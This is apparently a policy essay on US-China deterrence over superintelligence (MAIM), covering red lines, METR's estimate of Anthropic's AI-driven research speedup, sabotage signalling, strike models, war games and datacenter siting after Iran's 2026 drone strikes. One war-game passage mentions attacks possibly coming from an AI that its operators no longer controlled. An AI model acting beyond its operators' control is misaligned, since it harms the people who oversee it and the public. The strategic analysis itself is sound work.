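An invented example shows how little human decision-making might slow research down. Suppose a round of research takes ten working days, people spend one of them deciding what to do, and AI can do everything else 30 times faster. The round then takes 1.3 days, so research runs nearly eight times as fast while people still make every decision. If they cut their part to a quarter of a day by mostly approving what the AI suggests, research runs about 17 times as fast. Removing them makes it 30 times as fast.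 A rival would have reason to be alarmed well before the project met the definition of a recursion.

A line based on speed would avoid this loophole, and Anthropic, another leading American developer, has set one for itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one year. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then gave METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

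METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

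The wording of the threshold adds another difficulty. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace of progress has doubled, AI's contribution is a little under a doubling. Even people who accept METR's central estimate could therefore disagree about whether the company has crossed its threshold.

This was an unusually favourable test because METR had internal test scores, interviews with staff and information about three models more capable than any available to the public. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less evidence and would also face deliberate deception. Even with evidence as good as METR's, a government that had threatened to attack any project that doubled the pace of research would not have known whether to carry out the threat. METR has also found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

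Mazarr finds this gradual progress somewhat reassuring. He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, a red line is hard to draw but also less necessary. A later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly relies on making the AI industry more resilient.

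OpenAI's uneven success rates support part of this view. Anthropic's acceleration is less reassuring, because a company can improve in small steps and still leave its rivals little time to respond. According to METR, people still control the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, but there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. MIRI worries that a rival that waited until automated researchers were deployed would be reacting at the last possible moment.

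Gradual change also affects the kind of threat a state makes. Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which aims to preserve the status quo, from compellence, which aims to stop something already under way. Telling a country never to remove people from AI research would be deterrence. Telling it in late 2026 to reduce the amount of research its agents already do would be compellence, and its leaders would have to back down in public to comply. The longer governments wait to agree on a line, the more likely they are to need compellence.

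### Believing the threat and believing in the regime

In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues warn that this uncertainty would make each country watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia". There is no obvious threshold for a strike, so a government could mistake a routine change at a rival's laboratory for the decisive one. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

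Yet Mazarr says he and his co-authors also found the threat hard to believe. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

A vague threat could fail to restrain a country in calm times and still leave it frightened and quick to react in a crisis. While relations are quiet, a government can assume that the red line is still some way off and that its rival is bluffing. Once it learns that hackers have entered its datacenters, it may suddenly fear that it has already crossed the line.

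Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the situation. They are unsure whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM rests on preemption. This is a good answer on surviving a first strike but a poor one on red lines, visibility and shared understanding, which matter at least as much to a state that plans to strike first.

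Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a government would carry out its threat. Most people now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a datacenter as outrageous, but MAIM depends on governments seeing the training as the provocation. Chinese leaders could also decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. They must expect an attack or military escalation if they press ahead, which mostly depends on whether they think the rival considers further development extremely dangerous or decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum repeat a warning from nuclear history that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". They also note that AI keeps changing in a way that nuclear weapons do not, so rivals would have to keep revisiting their understanding.

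In AI, the person who unknowingly crosses a red line may well work for a private company. Lonergan points out that the firms developing advanced AI may be the real targets of deterrence and may want different things from their governments. A research manager could remove the last human check from an automated project to save time, without knowing that a foreign government treats its removal as crossing a red line. The two governments may also define a human check differently. Lonergan notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means for AI-enabled weapons. A ban on "fully autonomous" research would raise much the same question.

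### Ambiguity and talks

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines fixed in advance. They point out that the United States has warned of a nuclear response to cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. They also point to law, where terms such as "reasonable" guide behaviour without having an exact definition. But they accept that a threshold can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example.

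The power-grid example supports a narrower conclusion, because the uncertainty is mostly about the response. An attacker who blacks out several states knows that it has done something extreme, even if it cannot predict what will follow. The same is true of Taiwan, which MIRI uses to illustrate deterrence. Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do if China invaded, but an invasion would be easy to recognise. With an intelligence recursion, the rival might not know whether it had done anything to provoke a response.

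Lonergan's reading of cyber deterrence also limits the comparison. Great powers have struggled to deter each other from developing and using malicious cyber tools, but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific contexts. Building a superintelligence means developing a general capability rather than carrying out a specific attack such as taking down a power grid, and Lonergan expects it to be harder to deter than a particular use of military AI. But she allows that a believable threat to the energy, facilities and chips AI depends on might affect a rival's calculations.

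The legal comparison also fails, because no court will tell Washington and Beijing whether a particular research project is acceptable. People can live with a word like "reasonable" because courts apply it to particular cases and their decisions guide later behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that detailed, continuing talks would gradually clarify how each state would respond to specific developments. Official contacts between the two countries or unofficial meetings of experts could serve this purpose.

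Such talks would probably be most useful if they dealt with concrete cases, such as whether agents may launch training runs without approval or how many people must review a new model's design. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Common measures would give negotiators something more definite to discuss than "full autonomy", but companies would have a reason to make their numbers look smaller if a high figure could invite sabotage.

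Rivals can discuss a red line before they trust each other, and doing so can expose misunderstandings before anyone acts on them. But both governments have to take part to reach a shared understanding, whereas one government can keep its threats ambiguous on its own. The circularity objection also remains for any line that can't be seen from outside, because a state would need inspections to monitor the line it is using to demand inspections.

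### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja think that if talks fail, early, low-level attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. They recommend increasing the pressure in steps to show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. They also argue that an anonymous attack may deter developers. It is much harder to see how such an attack can communicate a government's red line when nobody knows which government was responsible.

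Sabotage works as a signal only if the target recognises that it has been attacked, so the better the sabotage is hidden, the less it communicates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival secretly ruins 5 of every 100 large training runs and that 20% of the other 95 disappoint for ordinary reasons. Of the 24 disappointing runs, only 5 were sabotaged, so a developer looking at one of them should put the chance of sabotage at about 21% and may reasonably blame its own engineers.

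A target that finds evidence of sabotage may still blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods. A third country that wanted the United States and China to weaken each other could use such imitation to provoke them.

Even when a state knows who sabotaged its project, it may not know why. Suppose that China discovers American sabotage in one of its projects and had thought there was a 50% chance that the project crossed Washington's red line. If the United States sabotages 80% of projects that cross the line and 60% of those that do not, because slowing a competitor is useful anyway, the discovery raises that chance only to 57%. If the United States sabotages just 10% of the projects it considers acceptable, the chance rises to 89%. Sabotage is a clear sign that a project crossed the line only if the attacker usually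 leaves permitted projects alone, which requires it to give up opportunities to slow its rival.

Sabotage would therefore work best as a signal if it damaged only the forbidden activity and stopped once the rival gave that activity up. The attacker could also privately tell the rival government that it was responsible, which would spare the rival's leaders a public humiliation and might make it easier for them to back down. But the admission would also confirm that the attacker had broken into a sensitive site, and the rival might respond to the intrusion instead of the message.

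How the target interpreted such a step would depend partly on its ideas about deterrence. Lonergan notes that American thinkers usually see the use of force as a sign that deterrence has failed, whereas in Russian thinking, deterrence is a continuum that includes periods of open conflict. A government could damage a training run as a warning, and its rival could see this as the first attack of a war. The two sides would need to discuss what such a warning meant before either sent one.

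## Models, war games and estimates of what sabotage alone can do

If sabotage could reliably stop a rival's project, the rival would fail to build superintelligence even if it misread every warning. Threats alone could then sustain the standoff, and inspections or agreed red lines would be useful but not necessary. If sabotage only delays the project, the two states still have to settle what happens when the delay ends. There is little direct evidence of what sabotage can do, so most of this section draws on calculations, war games and personal estimates.

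### How long strikes on compute would delay a project

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far the physical destruction of compute would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It covers the upper part of the escalation ladder and leaves out cyberattacks. It uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If better algorithms let a developer train the same system with half the processing, its effective compute doubles.

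The model first sets the effective compute needed for each milestone, such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or superintelligence. It then projects each country's hardware from a forecast of global compute and Epoch AI's data on datacenters. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of an attack, because the model assumes that legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips will decline. Next, the model estimates how fast algorithms improve, which also depends on compute because researchers need chips for experiments and for running automated research. Finally, it removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later each milestone arrives.

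| Scale of attack | What it destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest datacenters or part of the chip supply chain | Destroying 50–90% of existing compute barely changes the timeline. Hitting the supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early. |
| Medium | Both at once | The peak delay is not much longer, but late attacks remain more effective. |
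| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | Delays are much longer. |

The delays range from roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence gains at most three years in any of the scenarios. Even that delay would require successful strikes on several dozen sites inside a nuclear-armed country. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues wrote of hundreds of targets, but striking even several dozen would go far beyond the limited attack that a government might hope to pass off as a warning.

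Losing 90% of a country's compute can matter little if the country is adding new chips quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's stock of compute triples every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the chip supply alone. A year later the country has added twice its original stock in new chips, so it has 70% of the compute it would have had without the attack.

| Invented example, two years after the attack | Compute, as a share of what the country would have had | How far behind it is |
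|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute destroyed | 90% | 5 weeks |
| The same, with new supply also cut by 90% | 10% | 2.1 years |
| The same, with 90% of the remaining new chips destroyed as they come online | 2% | 3.6 years |

In a fast-growing industry, most of the chips that matter have not been made yet. An attacker therefore has to stop replacements from arriving, either by hitting suppliers in other countries or by bombing new datacenters for years, and a bombing campaign that long is hard to distinguish from a war.

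### The assumptions behind the delay

The example counts only hardware. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would grow ninefold annually, and a lasting 90% cut in hardware would cause a delay of about one year instead of two. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, the delay would be eight months. Fast software progress is one of the main reasons why, in the strike model, there is no permanent way to deny a rival superintelligence.

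It is uncertain how far this can be relied on. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, which makes rapid software progress easier to believe, but Anthropic had plenty of chips. A developer that had lost nine-tenths of its compute would run far fewer experiments. The strike model accounts for this, and in it each further loss of compute slows the developer more as the attacker approaches complete destruction. If a shortage of experiments limits progress more than the model assumes, the real delays would be longer.

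The defender can also pool the compute that survives. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute, and of all compute built later, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly offsets the effect of a medium attack. After a minimal attack, the leading project can end up further ahead than it would have been without the attack.

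Suppose a company uses 20% of its country's compute for research and an attack destroys 70% of the national total. If the company then receives nine-tenths of the remaining 30%, its researchers have 27% of the original total, which is more than they had before the attack. Other companies and their customers have lost nearly all their compute, while the project that alarmed the rival has more.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the attacker because it sets a pooled project after the attack against an unpooled one before it. Fear of losing a race could lead a government to pool its compute without any attack, and it would then have no more compute to pool after one. Pooling therefore offsets an attack most when the defender was not already racing at full speed, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify.

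Perhaps the most important assumption is that the defender keeps racing after an attack. Investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for another datacenter in a place that a foreign power had just bombed, so the government would probably have to step in. A government that hesitated, or whose voters wanted a settlement, would lose more time than in the model. The assumption is reasonable for a determined government, and MAIM has to restrain determined governments to prevent a bid for dominance. The figures are best read as estimates for that case. They also leave out damage to anything besides compute, and such damage could lengthen the delay.

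Either side would find it hard to time an attack. An early attack has the most effect because the target country has installed few of the chips it will need, but at that point there is little evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence. By the time powerful systems provide that evidence, most of the chips are in place.

According to the analysis accompanying the model, a preemptive Chinese strike is almost infeasible, since China would have to destroy more targets than the United States would, with a military less able to fight far from home. An attack on the chip supply chain would also hurt China's industry, which relies on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips. The threat of physical attack is therefore much less mutual than the name MAIM implies. China would have to depend on hackers and insiders, and nobody has estimated their effect on an AI project in comparable detail.

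### What players do in war games

Calculations of damage don't show whether leaders would order an attack, so researchers have used games to study this question. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND had only begun playing it by April 2026. It rightly describes its early results as initial observations and hypotheses, since a few games can suggest how a crisis might go wrong but are not enough to estimate how often it would.

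In RAND's other exercises, Americans played advisers to a president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which describes exercises set after the arrival of AGI, found that recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had. Those who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief helps deterrence by making the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also leaves less time to check whether the threat is justified.

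*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six RAND sessions held in 2025, in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, American intelligence learns of a Chinese AI system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. As the system comes into use, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the American economy and Taiwan.

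Many participants wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before it vanished, and several called this a "use-it-or-lose-it" situation. They had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do, and they did not know whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI that its operators no longer controlled, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

The sessions bear on whether threats can last. A rival's AI could close the security holes that cyberattacks depend on just as its project became alarming. A state that expected this might attack early, on poor evidence. However, the scenario assumed that access would disappear, so the exercise shows how experienced people might react to that loss but not how likely it is. Participants played only the American side, so the exercise also doesn't show how Chinese leaders would respond.

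MIRI describes two kinds of tabletop exercise, one of them based on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. The report calls this a stable dynamic. No espionage, cyberattack or physical strike had yet halted AI development in a game, though MIRI concedes that the sample is limited.

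This kind of stability would disappoint MAIM's proponents, since both sides still approach superintelligence, only more slowly. The result is consistent with the strike model but doesn't strongly confirm it, because in a tabletop exercise the rules or a facilitator determine how much damage an attack does. If sabotage is treated as a partial slowdown, the exercise can't show it stopping a project. The players' behaviour is better evidence. They were given the means of covert sabotage, and they used them and kept racing.

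### Whether rivals could settle into restraint

Mathematical games leave out personalities and show which choice serves each state best. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026) starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest do worse than if they had cooperated. The table gives one state's payoff in invented units.

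| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State sabotages | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gets one unit more from sabotage than from cooperation. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. In RAND's version, cooperation also brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or possible preemptive strikes makes the competition worse, but a risk of catastrophe shared by both countries can make cooperation possible.

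Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Suppose that any outcome other than mutual restraint carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. Sabotaging a restrained rival is then worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival sabotages, however, sabotage is still the better reply, worth 0.7 against 0 for restraint. Restraint therefore becomes rational, but only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too.

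RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models restraint between two states developing AGI. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, it can comply with a restraint arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, restraint depends on domestic oversight, because a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to the other state that they are complying. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the prospect of detection deters a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

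Detection also deters less as AGI approaches. In the first table, a state that cheats once gains one unit, but if its rival notices and abandons restraint, the state loses two units in every later round. If there is a 20% chance of AGI arriving before each new round, the state can expect four more rounds, and a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it can expect one more round, and the chance of detection has to be at least 50%. At 80%, even certain detection would not deter it, because too few rounds are likely to remain for its losses to outweigh the gain.

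A maiming attack might partly fill that gap. It takes effect at once and, by the strike model's estimate, could delay superintelligence by up to three years even at a late stage. But the attacker still has to notice the cheating first. Sytsma and Moon instead recommend tying what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved beforehand, and setting this up while detection is still good enough to support it. They also point out that whether restraint is possible depends on the state with more to lose from openness, and suggest helping that state build the means of oversight.

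### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability that MAIM will happen. He considers the case where the United States leads and China sabotages, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete. He gives his confidence in each of three claims, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's confidence |
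|---|---|
| China will expect an American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or its status as a great power, if nobody else has a comparable system. | 70% |
| China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. | 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war. | 60% |

Delaney expects Chinese leaders to become much more aware of AI's importance as its effects spread. A takeoff in AI capabilities lasting months to years would also give them time to notice it. A faster one might catch them unprepared, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Good spies would not solve that problem, because it is easier to learn what a rival is building than to predict how that technology will affect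 the balance of power.

The second claim rests on distrust. Delaney can imagine the United States training its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, but he doubts it would restrict itself that much. China, however, would fear retaliation and might prefer to keep up by copying or stealing American models. He thinks the strategic logic for attacking is strong but that institutions would struggle to act on it. An attack would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

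On the third, he expects the American public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. That would make it easier to persuade Washington to accept a settlement, though hawks might still block it.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. The figures are one person's judgements, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result, which rises to 39% if each is ten percentage points higher and falls to 15% if each is ten points lower. Delaney also mentored the project behind the strike model, so his estimate and the model are not wholly independent.

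Delaney's second claim already includes a six-month delay, so his figures put the chance of such a delay at 42%, and the 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. He mentions the most peaceful way for MAIM to work, in which Washington expects sabotage and never starts to race, but gives it no probability of its own, so the calculation leaves it out. The strike model, by contrast, is a reason to lower the estimate, because if a Chinese missile campaign is nearly infeasible, the six months would have to come mostly from less violent sabotage.

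### What a delay can buy

Even a temporary delay can stop a country from gaining dominance. If a country is a year ahead and an attack sets it back two years, it ends up a year behind, provided the attacker's own projects are unharmed. A leading country that foresaw this might decide that racing was pointless. This is probably the best argument that threats could work by themselves, and people who object that sabotage "only" delays a project tend to miss it.

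The problem is that sabotage puts the attacker in front, which gives its victim the same reason to sabotage it. Both sides could continue attacking each other for some time, as the teams in MIRI's exercises did, while algorithms kept improving. Each attack would also encourage the other side to move its best projects into hardened sites under military control, where the next attack would be less effective and outsiders would see less.

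Time gained by force is also hard to use for solving the problems that made superintelligence dangerous, because a country that has just lost its datacenters is likely to put its effort into recovering its position and defending itself, leaving little for research on keeping AI under control.

The delay is most valuable if both sides use it to agree on mutual limits. Delaney thinks that whether a standoff could then last for years or decades depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying is under pressure to break out first. He therefore recommends verification research both to people who favour MAIM and to those who would rather the United States raced ahead.

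One to three years is a short time for two hostile governments to design inspections, register their chips and learn to trust the results, especially just after one has attacked the other. They would be more likely to succeed if the methods already existed.

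## Remote siting and fortification: evidence from construction and wartime strikes

A state can start building datacenters in remote places on its own, before any verification scheme exists. Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea and its name, "city avoidance", from the nuclear age, when some strategists wanted missile silos well away from large cities. A strike on a remote datacenter would kill fewer people and put less pressure on the victim's government to retaliate.

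Delaney lists remote siting as an option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. He would also keep the sites apart from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Remoteness alone doesn't ensure this separation, because a datacenter in the desert can still share a power station with a hospital or stand next to an air base.

A remote datacenter is also a more tempting target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 1% chance of striking a datacenter near a city. The strike would kill 2,000 people and have a 4% chance of leading to a war that kills a million, so the expected death toll is 420. At a remote site, the strike would kill 20 people and, because it causes less outrage, have only a 1% chance of leading to the same war. With these numbers, remote siting reduces expected deaths unless it makes a strike more than about 4.2 times as likely.

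About 95% of the expected deaths in the city case come from the wider war. Most of the benefit of remote siting therefore depends on how the two governments would react to a strike, which the builder can't determine alone. The builder also accepts a greater risk of losing its project, and gets nothing in return if the rival keeps its datacenters in cities.

Remote siting protects a city only from attacks on the datacenter itself. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes assassinating leading AI researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would damage power grids and electronics across the country through an electromagnetic pulse. Remote siting protects against neither, so it also depends on the attacker striking only datacenters.

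### How companies choose sites

In the United States, private companies decide where to build datacenters, usually without considering deterrence. According to *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), the industry sees electricity, grid connections, water, climate risk and regulation as the main limits on new hyperscale datacenters, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. About 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity is in twenty markets.

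Operators used to spread their datacenters to be near users. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that AI companies instead cluster theirs where energy, government policy and network connections are favourable. Within one country, they lose little by moving away from users, since light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Delay matters more between continents. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the round trip to South Asia at 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150–200 milliseconds from the American east coast.

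Remote siting might save money. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) compares more than 4,000 regions and estimates that companies could cut construction costs by 44–47% by building datacenters where energy, fibre, water and land are favourable, instead of expanding energy systems to serve datacenters elsewhere. Such regions may still be populated, but the result suggests that building far from customers need not be expensive. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to run their own power plants, off the public grid. An attacker could then cut the power to a datacenter without also cutting it to a town.

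Companies in a hurry to open datacenters tend to choose places that already have buildings and power lines. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) heard that a new building for its first Colossus datacenter could take up to two years, so it looked for an empty factory and found one in an industrial park in South Memphis. Cleanview, a firm that tracks the industry, estimates that AI datacenters can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 1,000-megawatt site six months late would cost $5–6 billion in revenue. Few companies would give up that much to make their own datacenters more acceptable targets.

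Opposition from neighbours may do more to push new datacenters to remote sites than strategists have. In WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026), a man in Southaven, Mississippi, complains of inescapable noise from a SpaceXAI datacenter half a mile from his home. At least 15 American states have considered restricting or pausing new datacenters, though about half of those proposals have failed. A Southaven alderman now advises other towns to put datacenters far from homes. But opposition can also push them towards people with less influence. KeShaun Pearson, who campaigns against pollution in Memphis, says companies treat communities like his as "the path of least resistance".

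The two largest known AI datacenters are in very different surroundings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. In Epoch AI's newer figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is ahead with 1,246 megawatts. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order is uncertain.

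Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis. Its gas turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). A residents' group counted at least 10 schools and three daycares within two miles of the turbines. Even an attack on only the power plant would therefore take place in a residential area.

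New Carlisle is closer to what MAIM's proponents want. OODA Loop's *At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I.* describes the site as 1,200 acres of farmland outside the town, where seven datacenters replaced an empty cornfield within a year. Data Center Map's *Amazon AWS* places the campus southeast of New Carlisle, which is west of South Bend. A strike there would endanger far fewer people than one in Memphis, although the town is close by.

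China's government has more control over where datacenters go. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) describes a state-led national computing network that includes sites in Inner Mongolia. Some inland provinces reportedly subsidise up to half the electricity bill of large facilities that use Chinese chips. Yet Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* finds that the most advanced facilities are concentrated in the biggest and richest cities, while many western sites still do general computing and storage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes an exception, a 170-megawatt AI datacenter at Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, but Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much compute.

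### Research, customers and soldiers on the same chips

Even a remote datacenter would be a poor target for a limited attack if people elsewhere depended on it. Companies use the same sites to run experiments, train models and serve customers, and several users often share a site. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at Colossus 1. A rival that destroyed Colossus 2 to stop SpaceXAI's research would also interrupt the work of Anthropic and of customers who had done nothing to alarm that rival.

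When a datacenter has military customers, the government may well treat an attack on it as an attack on the country's defences, even if few people live nearby. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. A year later, the Justice Department argued in court that shutting down the power source for xAI's Colossus 2 datacenter would threaten national security.

Putting research in separate buildings would let an attacker target only the research. But companies have good reason to use the same chips for research and customers, since they can use spare capacity for research when customers need less. If a 1,000-megawatt site reserved for research left a tenth of its capacity unused, and the owner could otherwise have sold that capacity, the loss would be $1.0–1.2 billion a year at Cleanview's rate.

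The rival would also have to believe that research had been separated from other work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or where they keep each client's work, and that they can move work between sites almost seamlessly. A government could even host hospital records alongside a secret intelligence recursion so that any strike would look like an attack on patients. A state can separate research from other work on its own, but it can't show that it has done so without inspections.

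### Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS datacenter, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI considers this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

Accounts of what happened at the Bahraini site differ. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that AWS described the Emirati sites as "directly struck" but said a drone had landed near the Bahraini one. RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain attack deliberate and said it was meant to find out how such sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. An article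 from The Conversation, republished by Georgia Tech, leaves the question open.

A near miss looks much the same whether the drone was aimed at the datacenter or at something next to it, and Iranian media had a reason to claim success either way. RUSI is more confident that the strikes in the Emirates were deliberate, because Iran had been hitting targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and a datacenter is large. Under MAIM, doubts like those about Bahrain would be dangerous, since the targeted state would have to decide whether the strike was a warning.

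Iran said it struck Amazon's datacenters because the company supports the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). RUSI thinks Iran may also have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. It doubts that Iran knew whether the datacenters hosted any military work. They may not have, because the United States requires cloud companies to keep military data on American soil or American bases unless they have special authorisation.

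After the strikes, AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into separate groups of datacenters, called zones, so that a failure in one does not disable the rest. Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*, reports serious problems in two of the three Emirati zones and in one Bahraini zone.

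The disruption looked limited and local at first, but it lasted. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a September Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, found more than 130 computing services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored only five in each. Later that month it said it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. By then most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Moving the same buildings into empty desert would have reduced the danger from the explosions but not the outages.

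The strikes are weak evidence about MAIM. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and it attacked during a war that had already begun. Neither Iran nor the Emirates has nuclear weapons. China would face a far greater risk if it struck Texas in peacetime, and the Gulf war reveals little about whether it would take that risk.

The wartime strikes show that datacenters have become targets for more than one side. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a datacenter of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran. This somewhat weakens Wildeford and Delaney's point that most people would find such a strike outrageous, though only for strikes in wartime.

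The attacks also drew attention to how easily a datacenter can be disabled. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said that knocking out some of the chillers, the machines that cool the building, can take it fully offline. Epoch AI uses chillers, which are often visible in satellite images, to estimate a datacenter's size. A state that buried or covered its cooling equipment would therefore make the datacenter harder for a rival to attack, but also make its size harder to estimate.

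### The Emirati response

After the strikes, the Emirates began moving away from the kind of exposed site that MAIM's proponents favour. They had planned a single 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, built with American partners. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, electronic jamming, and sites inside mountains for military data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

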